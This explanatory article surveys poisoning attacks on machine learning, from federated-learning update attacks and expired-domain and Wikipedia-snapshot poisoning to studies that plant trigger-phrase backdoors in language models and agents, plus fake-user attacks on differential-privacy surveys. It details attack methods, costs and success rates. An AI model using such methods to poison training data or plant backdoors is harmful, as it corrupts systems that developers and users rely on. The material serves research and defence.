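# Data poisoning and learning-process poisoning: how attacks on training differ by where the adversary intervenes

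## Two places to attack training

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets those numbers from examples. A spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate. A language model learns from text, much of it from the web. A poisoning attack interferes with training so that the finished model behaves incorrectly in a way that benefits the attacker. In an evasion attack, by contrast, the attacker leaves the model alone and disguises the inputs it receives once it is in use. Because poisoning corrupts the model itself, its effects can last, as *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, points out.

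Attackers have tried this on live products that kept learning from whatever the public sent them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, records two cases from around 2016. Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and took it down within 24 hours because users had poisoned it through their conversations. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam classifier.

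### Collection and computation

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) divides training into dataset collection, in which somebody gathers the examples, and the learning process, in which an algorithm computes a model from them. An attacker can interfere with either. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the examples, for instance by adding emails, editing web pages or changing the labels on images, and the algorithm then runs on them as its designers intended. Learning-process poisoning changes the computation itself. The attacker alters the updates, the order in which the algorithm processes the data, or the code that measures error, so the model can come out wrong even when the examples are sound.

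Research on data poisoning assumes that the learning process keeps its integrity. By contrast, Fang and colleagues study an attacker who corrupts the learning process and adds no malicious examples to any dataset. Reject on Negative Impact, a long-standing defence, measures how much each training example hurts the model's accuracy and discards the worst ones. It has nothing to discard when the dataset is clean, so Fang and colleagues had to adapt it to judge the participants' submitted models instead. Most research has focused on data poisoning. According to *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025), poisoning attacks nearly always modify the training data and only sometimes take over part or all of the training procedure.

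### One step of gradient descent

Most modern models learn by gradient descent, and an attacker could tamper with the computations in each step. The algorithm first scores the model's errors with a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, a vector with one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with that parameter. Finally, it moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

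A model with one parameter, w, predicts y as w times x. If w is 2 and the training example is x = 3, y = 9, the model predicts 6. The squared-error loss is (6 − 9)² = 9, and its gradient is 2 × 3 × (6 − 9) = −18. With a learning rate (the step size) of 0.01, the new w is 2 − 0.01 × (−18) = 2.18. The prediction rises to 6.54 and the loss falls to about 6.05.

A data poisoner who changes the label from 9 to 3 turns the gradient into +18, and the step lowers w to 1.82 even though every line of the algorithm ran correctly. An attacker with access to the computation can leave the label at 9 and replace the gradient with, say, 1,000, which sends w to −8. The data poisoner would struggle to match that. If the collector accepts only labels between 0 and 20, then with x at 3 the gradient must stay between −84 and 36, whereas a forged gradient has no such limits unless somebody checks it. It is much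 harder to say whether this gap persists in real systems, where a data poisoner may have thousands of examples and training steps to work with.

### Federated learning

In a central training run, one organisation holds the data and does the computing, so an outsider can usually reach only the data. Federated learning also gives outsiders access to the computing, because the participants, called clients, keep their own data and do part of the training themselves. Clients may be phones, or hospitals that want a joint model without sharing patient records. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, lists uses of federated learning that include next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit rating at the Chinese bank WeBank.

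Training repeats three steps:

1. The server sends the current global model, w, to all the clients or to a random selection of them.
2. Each client i improves the model on its own data. With a single gradient step, it computes wᵢ = w − α · ∂F(w, Bᵢ)/∂w, where F is the loss, Bᵢ is a random batch of the client's examples and α is the learning rate. It sends the result, its local update, back to the server.
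3. The server combines the local updates into a new global model by some formula, the aggregation rule: w = A(w₁, w₂, …, wₘ).

The simplest aggregation rule, the mean, is very fragile. Suppose ten clients all hold the example above and nine honestly send 2.18. If the tenth sends −99.62, the mean is −8, so one client has chosen the global model. The median of the same ten numbers is still 2.18. Researchers have proposed the median and several other robust aggregation rules for this reason, and Fang and colleagues set out to break those rules.

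An attacker who controls a client can corrupt its examples and then follow the protocol, or ignore the examples and send the server any numbers they like. Someone who poisons a web page can only corrupt the data. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Sagar, Li and colleagues, 2023) notes that the server can see neither the clients' data nor their training. The server therefore has little evidence for telling the client's two attacks apart.

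### What the attacker wants

Attacks also differ by goal. An untargeted attack makes the model worse overall, perhaps until it is unusable. A targeted attack changes chosen outputs, such as the classification of one particular email, and leaves the rest alone. A backdoor changes outputs only when a trigger is present, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. To use a backdoor, the attacker must plant it during training and later show the trigger to the finished model. Many papers, including *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), use older terms from computer security. They call untargeted attacks "availability attacks" and group targeted attacks and backdoors together as "integrity attacks".

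None of these goals belongs to one half of training. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has examples of all six combinations:

| Goal | Through the data | Through the learning process |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Spam emails stuffed with words from legitimate mail, so that the filter starts blocking real messages | Federated clients send updates that lower the global model's accuracy |
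| Targeted | Subtly altered training images, with their labels untouched, change the answer for one chosen image | Tampering with the random numbers used in training lowers accuracy on chosen classes |
| Backdoor | Training images with a small added patch and a false label teach the model to obey the patch | Federated clients send updates that build in a trigger |

Zhang and colleagues report that attacks on the computation are mainly untargeted and attacks on the data are typically targeted. This pattern is partly due to the selection of attacks in the benchmark. Only two of the 15 are pure data poisoning, and one of those is label flipping, which can be targeted or untargeted. Zhang and colleagues ran the targeted version. The earliest poisoning attacks in the NIST taxonomy, against a generator of computer-worm signatures in 2006 and spam filters in 2008, also don't fit the pattern well,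 because they were untargeted attacks on the data.

Data poisoning attacks also differ in whether they change the label. In label flipping, the attacker gives an example the wrong label, which a person inspecting the dataset may notice. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker slightly alters the example but leaves it correctly labeled, which is much harder to spot by inspection.

### The names

"Data poisoning" means roughly the same thing everywhere, but learning-process poisoning has no settled name. When a client carries it out, papers on federated learning mostly call it "model poisoning". Fang and colleagues call it "local model poisoning", because their attacker manipulates the local models that clients send in, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) calls it "model update poisoning". Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) distinguish two forms in *An Equivalence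 Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*. In their "model attack", the client fixes a crafted local model and then honestly computes the gradient that follows from it. In their "gradient attack", the client sends a crafted gradient directly and can send a new one every round.

NIST uses "model poisoning" more broadly, for any attack in which the adversary controls the model or its parameters. This includes malicious federated updates. It also includes a supplier offering a pre-trained model that already contains a backdoor, in which case the buyer's own data and computation may both be sound. Attacks on code don't fit neatly into this category. The taxonomy lists control of the source code and control of the model as separate entries among six attacker capabilities, yet it classifies the attack on training's random numbers as model poisoning in the supply chain. "Learning-process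 poisoning" covers both altered code and altered updates, but not models that were already compromised when the buyer received them.

"Byzantine" is the most confusing of these terms. It comes from distributed computing, where a Byzantine component may behave in any way. Fang and colleagues use "Byzantine failures" for both innocent system faults and attacks. For Farhadkhani and colleagues, a Byzantine worker may report any gradient. Zhang and colleagues use "Byzantine attacks" for untargeted attacks meant to stop training from converging, while Sagar and colleagues list the Byzantine attack as a form of data poisoning. The most useful sense is the general one, in which a Byzantine client may send anything, adapt to what it observes and collude with other clients. A theorem that holds against Byzantine clients therefore covers both broken phones and deliberate attackers.

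Some papers treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning, which is sound for a federated client because a client that can send any update can send the one that honest training on poisoned data would have produced. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* concludes that a defence able to stop a fully informed attacker from poisoning updates would also stop data poisoning. But an intruder who can only reorder the batches in a central training run cannot choose updates freely, so data poisoning is not a special case of every attack on the learning process.

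Like the division between collection and learning process, Zhang and colleagues' scheme sorts attacks by the point at which the attacker acts. It也divides attacks on the learning process by timing. In training-time poisoning, the client changes its own settings, such as the learning rate or the loss function. In post-training poisoning, it lets training finish and then alters the result, for example by flipping the sign of every number. In update-time poisoning, it looks at what other clients are sending and shapes its own update to blend in. A separate category, hybrid poisoning, covers attacks on both collection and the learning process. The attacker typically trains on images with a backdoor trigger and then scales up the resulting update so that it still has an effect after averaging.

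Across the benchmark's 2,040 combinations of attack, defence and setting, four of the five best defences against data poisoning were aggregation rules designed against model poisoning. This does not establish that the point of attack hardly matters to a defender, because Zhang and colleagues counted hybrids as data poisoning, and hybrids make up five of the seven attacks in that group. The result also comes from federated learning, where every attack reaches the server as an update, however the client produced it. It does not carry over to a web page added to a central dataset, which never passes through an aggregation rule.

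### Four questions to ask of any attack

An attack's label therefore indicates fairly little about how dangerous it is. More useful questions are what the attacker must control, when they must commit, what they can send, and what evidence remains afterwards.

*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) describes four increasing levels of power for a corrupted device. In static data poisoning, the device can change its own data before training starts, but not afterward. In adaptive data poisoning, it can also read the current global model in each round and change its data in response. In update poisoning, it can replace the local computation with any procedure it likes. A Byzantine device, in the paper's stricter sense of the word, can also misbehave during the aggregation protocol. A data poisoner therefore does not have to commit in advance if the system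 keeps collecting new data, as Tay and the Gmail filter did.

An attacker is limited to values the receiver will accept, like the labels between 0 and 20 in the example above. Farhadkhani and colleagues study systems in which each client keeps a personal model and is penalized for its distance from the shared model. Their server ignores any gradient that no personal model could have produced. If the penalty is the squared distance between the two models, this check excludes nothing, because some personal model could produce any given vector. If the penalty is the unsquared distance multiplied by a constant λ, no honest gradient is longer than λ, so the attacker's gradients can't be either.

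Data poisoning can be harder to prove than a gradient attack, even though the poisoned examples remain in the dataset. The NIST taxonomy describes "poison forensics", a technique that traces a model's bad behaviour in use back to the training examples responsible. A forged update leaves a trace only if the server keeps the updates, and many federated systems cannot keep individual updates because they use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined result. Yet Farhadkhani and colleagues expect gradient attacks to arouse more suspicion during training, because the attacker changes their messages in response to what they see. A data poisoner can hand over the entire dataset and prove that they did every calculation correctly. Where honest people disagree, such as about which posts count as abusive, the poisoner can also insist that the data are their opinion.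 A server that discards those data as an outlier may, by the same rule, discard a real minority's view.

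## Poisoned web pages in language-model training data

A language model spends most of its training on pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text, mostly from the web. Anyone can put text on the web, so an attacker can carry out the simplest form of data poisoning by publishing a page, or editing somebody else's, and waiting for a developer to collect it.

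For years, most papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could get bad examples into the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could do this. They found one weakness in datasets that consist of links and another in the scheduled copies of Wikipedia.

### Links whose content changes

Many large image datasets are published only as lists of web addresses with captions, because of storage costs, copyright and privacy. Each user downloads the images separately, and by then an address may lead to something else. Carlini and colleagues call attacks that exploit this "split-view poisoning", because the maintainer and the user see different content. An attacker can carry one out by buying expired domain names and serving new images from the old addresses.

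For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of either LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, or the larger COYO-700M. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a set of celebrity faces from 2014. But even COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the earliest domains in it had already expired.

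To test whether so few images could matter, Carlini and colleagues trained an image-and-text model after replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of the data, 0.00025% of the total, and leaving the captions unchanged. The model misclassified a chosen image as the attacker wanted 60% of the time. In a second test, the attack got a chosen image flagged as not safe for work more than 90% of the time. They also bought some expired domains, logged the requests, and counted over 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

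The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file does. The maintainer publishes a hash for each image, and the user's software discards any image that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. Three datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

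Hash checks reject many harmless files, because websites routinely resize and recompress images. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Strict checking would discard most of the surviving images to keep out a few bad ones. It would also miss any file poisoned before the maintainer indexed it, because that file would match its recorded hash.

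### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes regular copies of the whole encyclopedia. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time would rarely appear in a copy. But Wikipedia copied its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, going through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. An attacker could edit the article just before then, and the edit would stay in the copy even if someone reverted it soon afterwards.

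About 32% of reversions took more than an hour. Combining these delays with the prediction errors, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The median for other languages was 8.2%, and the worst case was 25.3%. The researchers calculated these figures from edit histories and made no edits. The estimates don't account for the blocks and rate limits that would probably stop anyone from vandalising hundreds of thousands of articles at once. Those limits would be less of an obstacle to an attacker who needs to poison only a few hundred.

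Carlini and colleagues suggested copying Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours. If moderators take 2.5 hours on average to catch a bad edit, about 90% of articles would then be safe from a randomly timed bad edit (1 − 2.5/24). Wikipedia could also hold each copy for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before release, which would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Both measures depend on a human noticing the edit, so a plausible falsehood in a rarely visited article might survive either.

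### Comments under other people's articles

Most pretraining text comes instead from broad crawls of the web, above all Common Crawl. This public archive supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Nobody moderates the whole web or has a trusted copy of it to compare a crawl against.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted by an attacker would reach the final dataset. To avoid posting on live sites, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones in saved pages. About 3.4% of pages had comments. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and 5.5% of those then survived the filters used for Dolma 3. Together, these rates imply that a poisoned comment would reach the dataset from about 0.13% of all pages (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055).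 For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents.

The filters removed most of the pages for reasons unrelated to the poison. Pages with their original comments survived at a similar rate, 7.2%. The filters score whole documents on features such as length, repetition, language and general quality, and a comment of about 40 words barely changes a page's score. Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference because it compared whole pages, and the same comment appeared under different articles.

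The route matters, though. Graf and colleagues also tried advertisements, which failed because a basic crawler saves the page before the advertisement loads.

### The 250-document experiment

Until 2025, researchers usually expressed the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger models were safer because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, using what were then the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning. The work was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute.

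The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. Training every combination three times produced 72 models.

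The poisoned documents planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a fixed trigger phrase. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and gibberish scores very high. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

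The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Anthropic's published charts show that with 250 documents, the smallest model ended at about 240 and the others at roughly 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes largely overlapped.

### A constant count and a constant percentage

A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with the number of tokens an attacker would need to poison 0.1% of the training data, a rate used in earlier work. The last row is a hypothetical training run far larger than any in the experiment.

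| Training data | Documents needed if the attack takes 0.1% | Share of the data in 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 15 trillion tokens | about 8.9 million | 0.000003% |

If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, the work grows with the dataset. But if a fixed number of documents is enough, the attacker has no extra work in a larger dataset and more places to hide the documents.

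The 600-million-parameter model needed about the same number of poisoned documents whether it trained on half or double the usual amount of text. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may have helped offset the dilution, but model size therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Extra clean text probably has little effect because it almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to make the model unlearn what the trigger means.

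The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. According to a formula they fitted to the results, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 for 80% success, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000.

Later work supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage, but it does not support the figure of 250. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with a backdoor that makes an agent secretly call a tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, however little clean data accompanied them, and success became common only at about 1,000 or more. Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*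 (2026), a model learned to answer in German whenever a user gave the name Michael. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the backdoor worked best when 30% of the examples were poisoned, succeeding 58.7% of the time, and it never worked when all of them were poisoned.

The rule is different for an attacker who wants to make the model worse in general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) mixed corrupted text into pretraining data and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. Δ followed a power law in the poisoned share ε, roughly Δ = C·εᵃ. If C and a stay fixed, diluting the poison weakens this attack, as the percentage rule would suggest. In the simplest theory, a is 2 because the poison shifts the parameters in proportion to ε, and the loss near its minimum rises with the square of the shift. The measured exponents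 were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time.

The main objection to the 250-document result is that gibberish is easy to teach. Souly and colleagues did not test more complex behaviours, or models above 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Anthropic adds that attackers are limited mainly by whether they can get into the dataset at all, since somebody who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

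Graf and colleagues' estimate implies that an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, or post about 6,300 comments if they skip pages without a comment section. An attacker could automate this. But a 40-word comment is much shorter than the documents in the experiment, and nobody has shown that 250 such comments would plant the same backdoor.

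### Whether later training removes the poison

After pretraining, developers usually give a model supervised fine-tuning on example answers. They often follow this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks. Souly and colleagues did not apply these stages to the models they had poisoned to produce gibberish. They tried a simple substitute on other models, which they had poisoned to switch from English to German. Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate to almost zero in one model and below 30% in another. This test favoured the defender because the training targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted, whereas a real developer would not know what to target.

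Experiments with more ordinary training have produced conflicting results. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault. Fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters but under 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which attackers controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data. Three of the four planted behaviours survived both fine-tuning and DPO, while a backdoor for bypassing safety training was less persistent. The attack that made models produce gibberish survived even when attackers controlled only 0.001% of the data.

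The most thorough test is by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's program when it encountered a certain kind of file path. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.0% of test prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The smallest model did so on 13.1% of prompts after reinforcement learning. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor.

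However, 0.1% of this dataset was about 500,000 documents, which would be a very large campaign. With 2,500 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the final figure was 1.4% in a single training run, so the attack mostly failed even with ten times the well-known 250 documents. This suggests that harder behaviours need many more documents, at least if they are to survive the rest of training. It does not refute the finding that a constant count is enough, because Hu and colleagues kept the dataset the same size throughout and so could not separate the effect of the count from that of the percentage.

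The form of the poison may explain part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues got their 92.7% with poison that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if documenting how a system worked. When they wrote the poison as sample conversations, the figure fell to 3.2%. They think clean training overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but does not remove a false belief. Graf and colleagues used questions and answers, which are closer to the sample conversations.

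Later clean training also has mixed effects on backdoors planted during fine-tuning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean DPO switched one off, but in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), clean reinforcement learning strengthened backdoors that had rarely activated before. Developers therefore can't rely on later training to undo poisoning that poor data collection let in.

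### Looking for poison in the dataset

Defenders have the advantage of moving second, as Anthropic stresses. The attacker must choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then take time to inspect the dataset and the model. If an attack needs 250 documents, the attacker must plant 2,500 to get enough past a filter that catches 90% of them, and 25,000 if the filter catches 99%. But the filter must also spare clean text, which is difficult at the scale of training data. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the 260 billion tokens in Souly and colleagues' largest run, it would flag about 600 clean tokens for every poisoned one, and checking the flagged text by hand would be slow.

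Filters can inspect only the text, and well-made poisoned text looks ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones. Three anomaly detectors and a language model used as a judge did poorly, and most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. Looking for patterns across the whole dataset seems more promising, since an attacker's examples must all push the model the same way. *TraceGuard* (2026) applies this idea to images with captions. It suppressed a range of attacks without information about how much of the data was poisoned, but it also removed examples from clean datasets, and an attacker who knows the method may be able to evade it.

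Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish poison, which was the easiest to spot, but preserved about two thirds of the false claims.

Provenance records list where a document came from and when. With them, a developer could give less weight to pages that let anyone post, strip out comments, or compare two crawls of the same page and treat new comments with suspicion, as Graf and colleagues propose. These defences don't require recognising poisoned text, but honest new material looks just as unfamiliar. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) illustrates this problem in a system that involves no training and looks up building rules when it answers. A list of approved hashes was the most effective defence, but it could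 not distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine amendment. A training dataset that admits only familiar sources would have the same problem with new material.

Hu and colleagues doubt that anyone can guarantee clean data and consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run. That check works whatever the trigger, but only for backdoors that end in a recognisably harmful action.

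## Fake users in surveys protected by local differential privacy

In local differential privacy (LDP), each user's device randomises the answer before sending it, so a company can estimate how common each answer is while learning little about any one user. Google has used LDP to survey the homepages of Chrome users, Microsoft to measure how people use applications in Windows 10, and Apple to find out which emojis are popular on iOS. Unlike a developer who collects web pages, these companies can't read the original data, so they have little means of telling an honest report from a fake one. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, worked out how much a small group of fake users can gain from this.

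### Counting answers through the noise

In a survey with one sensitive yes-or-no question, each respondent might give the true answer with probability 0.75 and the opposite answer otherwise. If 40% of the replies are "yes", the surveyor can estimate that the true answer is "yes" for about 30% of respondents, because 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.4. But the surveyor can't be confident that any one person's reply is true.

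LDP puts a number on this protection. A protocol satisfies ε-LDP if, for any two answers v₁ and v₂ and any report y,

Pr(y | v₁) ≤ e^ε × Pr(y | v₂).

In other words, no report may be more than e^ε times as likely under one answer as under another. The largest ratio in the survey above is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Researchers call ε the privacy budget. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise.

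Protocols for longer lists of answers, such as homepages, have three steps. The user's device encodes the item in some format and perturbs it at random, and the collector then aggregates all the reports into estimated frequencies. Two common protocols differ in the first two steps:

- In k-ary randomised response (kRR), the encoding is just the item itself. If there are d items, the device reports the true one with probability p = e^ε/(d − 1 + e^ε) and each of the others with probability q = 1/(d − 1 + e^ε).
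- In optimised unary encoding (OUE), the encoding is a row of d bits, with a 1 at the user's item and 0 everywhere else. The device keeps that 1 with probability p = 1/2 and turns each 0 into a 1 with probability q = 1/(e^ε + 1).

A kRR report supports the single item it names, and an OUE report supports every item that has a 1. If a fraction f of users hold an item, the expected share of reports that support it is fp + (1 − f)q, which equals q + f(p − q). The collector solves this for f:

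f = (share of supporting reports − q) / (p − q).

Noise brings p and q close together, so dividing by p − q magnifies every report. With OUE and ε = 1, p − q is about 0.231, and each additional supporting report adds about 4.3 people to the item's estimated count. With kRR and 1,024 items, p is 0.00265 and q is 0.00097, so each one adds about 597. This magnification corrects for the noise in honest users' reports, but the collector also applies it to reports that never went through the randomiser.

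### Lying about the item and forging the report

In the threat model of Cao and colleagues, n genuine users and m fake ones take part, and β = m/(n + m) is the fraction of users who are fake. The attacker wants to raise the estimated frequency of some target items, for example to make a phishing site look like a popular homepage. Because the randomising software runs on users' devices, the attacker can study it and knows all its parameters. At the prices the paper cites for phone-verified Google accounts, $0.03 to $0.50 each, an attacker could buy enough accounts to make up 5% of the participants in a survey with a million genuine users for about $1,600 to $26,000.

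The paper compares three attacks. In the random perturbed-value attack, each fake user sends a random report in the right format. In the random item attack, the fake user picks a target item and then runs the protocol honestly. In the maximal gain attack, the fake user skips the randomiser and sends whichever valid report supports the most targets. For kRR, that means naming a target. For OUE, it means sending a row of bits with a 1 at every target and enough 1s at random other positions to match the average honest report. That average is about 276 when there are 1,024 items and ε is 1.

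The gain is the rise in the target's expected estimate. If a fake user's report supports the target with probability s, the expected share of supporting reports after the attack is (1 − β)(q + f(p − q)) + βs. Putting this into the estimator and subtracting f leaves

gain = β × [(s − q)/(p − q) − f].

A fake user who lies about the item but randomises honestly has s = p, so the gain is β(1 − f). The noise cancels out, and each liar counts as one person. A forged report has s = 1, so the gain is β × [(1 − q)/(p − q) − f]. This is the largest gain any attack can achieve, because s can't exceed 1.

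Suppose 5% of users are fake, ε is 1, and the only target has a true frequency of 0.01:

- Fake users who lie but randomise honestly gain 0.05 × 0.99, or about 0.05. The estimate rises from 1% to 6%.
- Fake users who forge OUE reports gain 0.05 × (3.164 − 0.01), or about 0.16. The estimate rises to 17%.
- Fake users who forge kRR reports, with 1,024 items, gain about 30. The item appears to have 30 times as many holders as the survey has users.

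A frequency of 30 is impossible, so a collector has an obvious reason to normalise the estimates, adjusting them until none is negative and they sum to 1. kRR is also a poor choice for so many items, since it is the most accurate option only when d is below 3e^ε + 2, or about ten items here. The OUE result may be more worrying because 17% is believable.

During data collection under local differential privacy (LDP), a fake user can falsify either the input to the randomiser on their own device or the message sent to the collector. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, call these input poisoning and output poisoning. Cao and colleagues count both as data poisoning, even though output poisoning interferes with the randomiser's computation. This is reasonable because the collector's own calculation runs as designed and only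 estimates frequencies, without training a model. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Key-Value Data*, separate attacks on LDP from both training-data and training-process poisoning, because the calculations in LDP are so different from training.

In the OUE example, cryptography that forced every device to run the randomiser would cut the attacker's gain from 0.16 to 0.05. Fake users could no longer choose the message they send, but they could still lie about their input.

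### Stronger privacy, weaker security

An OUE report can support many items at once, so the forger's total gain grows with the number of targets, r. If F is the targets' combined true frequency, the maximal gain attack achieves

- β(2r − F) + 2βr/(e^ε − 1) against OUE, and
- β(1 − F) + β(d − r)/(e^ε − 1) against kRR.

In both formulas, ε appears only in the denominator, so the gain grows as ε shrinks. Stronger privacy therefore makes the maximal gain attack stronger, a security-privacy tradeoff that Cao and colleagues state as a theorem. When honest users add more noise, the collector has to magnify all reports more to correct for it, including the forged ones, which contain no noise. The table applies the formulas to the same example, with 5% fake users, one target of true frequency 0.01, and 1,024 items.

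| ε | Gain from lying | Gain from forged OUE reports | Gain from forged kRR reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 486 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 79 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.7 |

Fake users who lie about their data gain the same amount at every ε. Forging OUE reports is still about twice as effective as lying even when privacy is weak, because randomization preserves the 1 for an honest user's own item only half the time, while a forged 1 is never randomized.

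The theorem applies to attackers who want to push an estimate as high as possible, but others want to move it to a particular value. Li and colleagues imagine a company that surveys its customers' incomes and a rival that wants the survey to produce a plausible but wrong mean and variance. The rival first estimates the honest total, from earlier published results or by compromising a few real users, and then chooses fake reports that bring the mean and variance to its targets. Noise in the honest users' reports makes this attack less accurate, so a larger ε, which means less noise, helps the attacker. Li and colleagues call this "security-privacy consistency", the reverse of the tradeoff.

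However, strong privacy did little to stop the attack in their experiments. On data about payments to retired San Francisco employees, with 10% fake users and ε = 1, the attack came within 0.03% of the target mean and 0.93% of the target variance. With ε = 0.1, it still came within 2.2% and 4%. For stochastic rounding, one of the two protocols they attacked, their formula for which targets are within reach also implies that a smaller ε lets the same number of fake users reach more distant targets. More privacy therefore makes the attack less precise but extends its range, which is compatible with the tradeoff.

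Key-value data are a more genuine exception to the tradeoff. Each user holds pairs such as an app and a rating, and the collector estimates both how popular each app is and its mean rating. Wu and colleagues attacked both estimates simultaneously in three protocols. In one of these, PrivKVM, stronger privacy increased the attacker's gain in estimated popularity when there was one target, made no difference with two, and reduced the gain with more than two. A designer can't assume that the tradeoff holds for a new protocol without calculating the gain.

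### Ten targets in the top fifteen

Cao and colleagues tested their attacks on one synthetic dataset and two real ones. The synthetic dataset had a million users and 1,024 items, a few very common and most rare. The real datasets were 548,868 San Francisco fire department records, whose items were 244 unit numbers, and 389,894 US census records, whose items were 102 cities. On the synthetic data, with the same settings as in the example above, the forger's gain against OUE was 82 times the standard deviation of the estimate. Anyone who knew the true figure could tell that this wasn't ordinary noise, but the collector doesn't have that figure.

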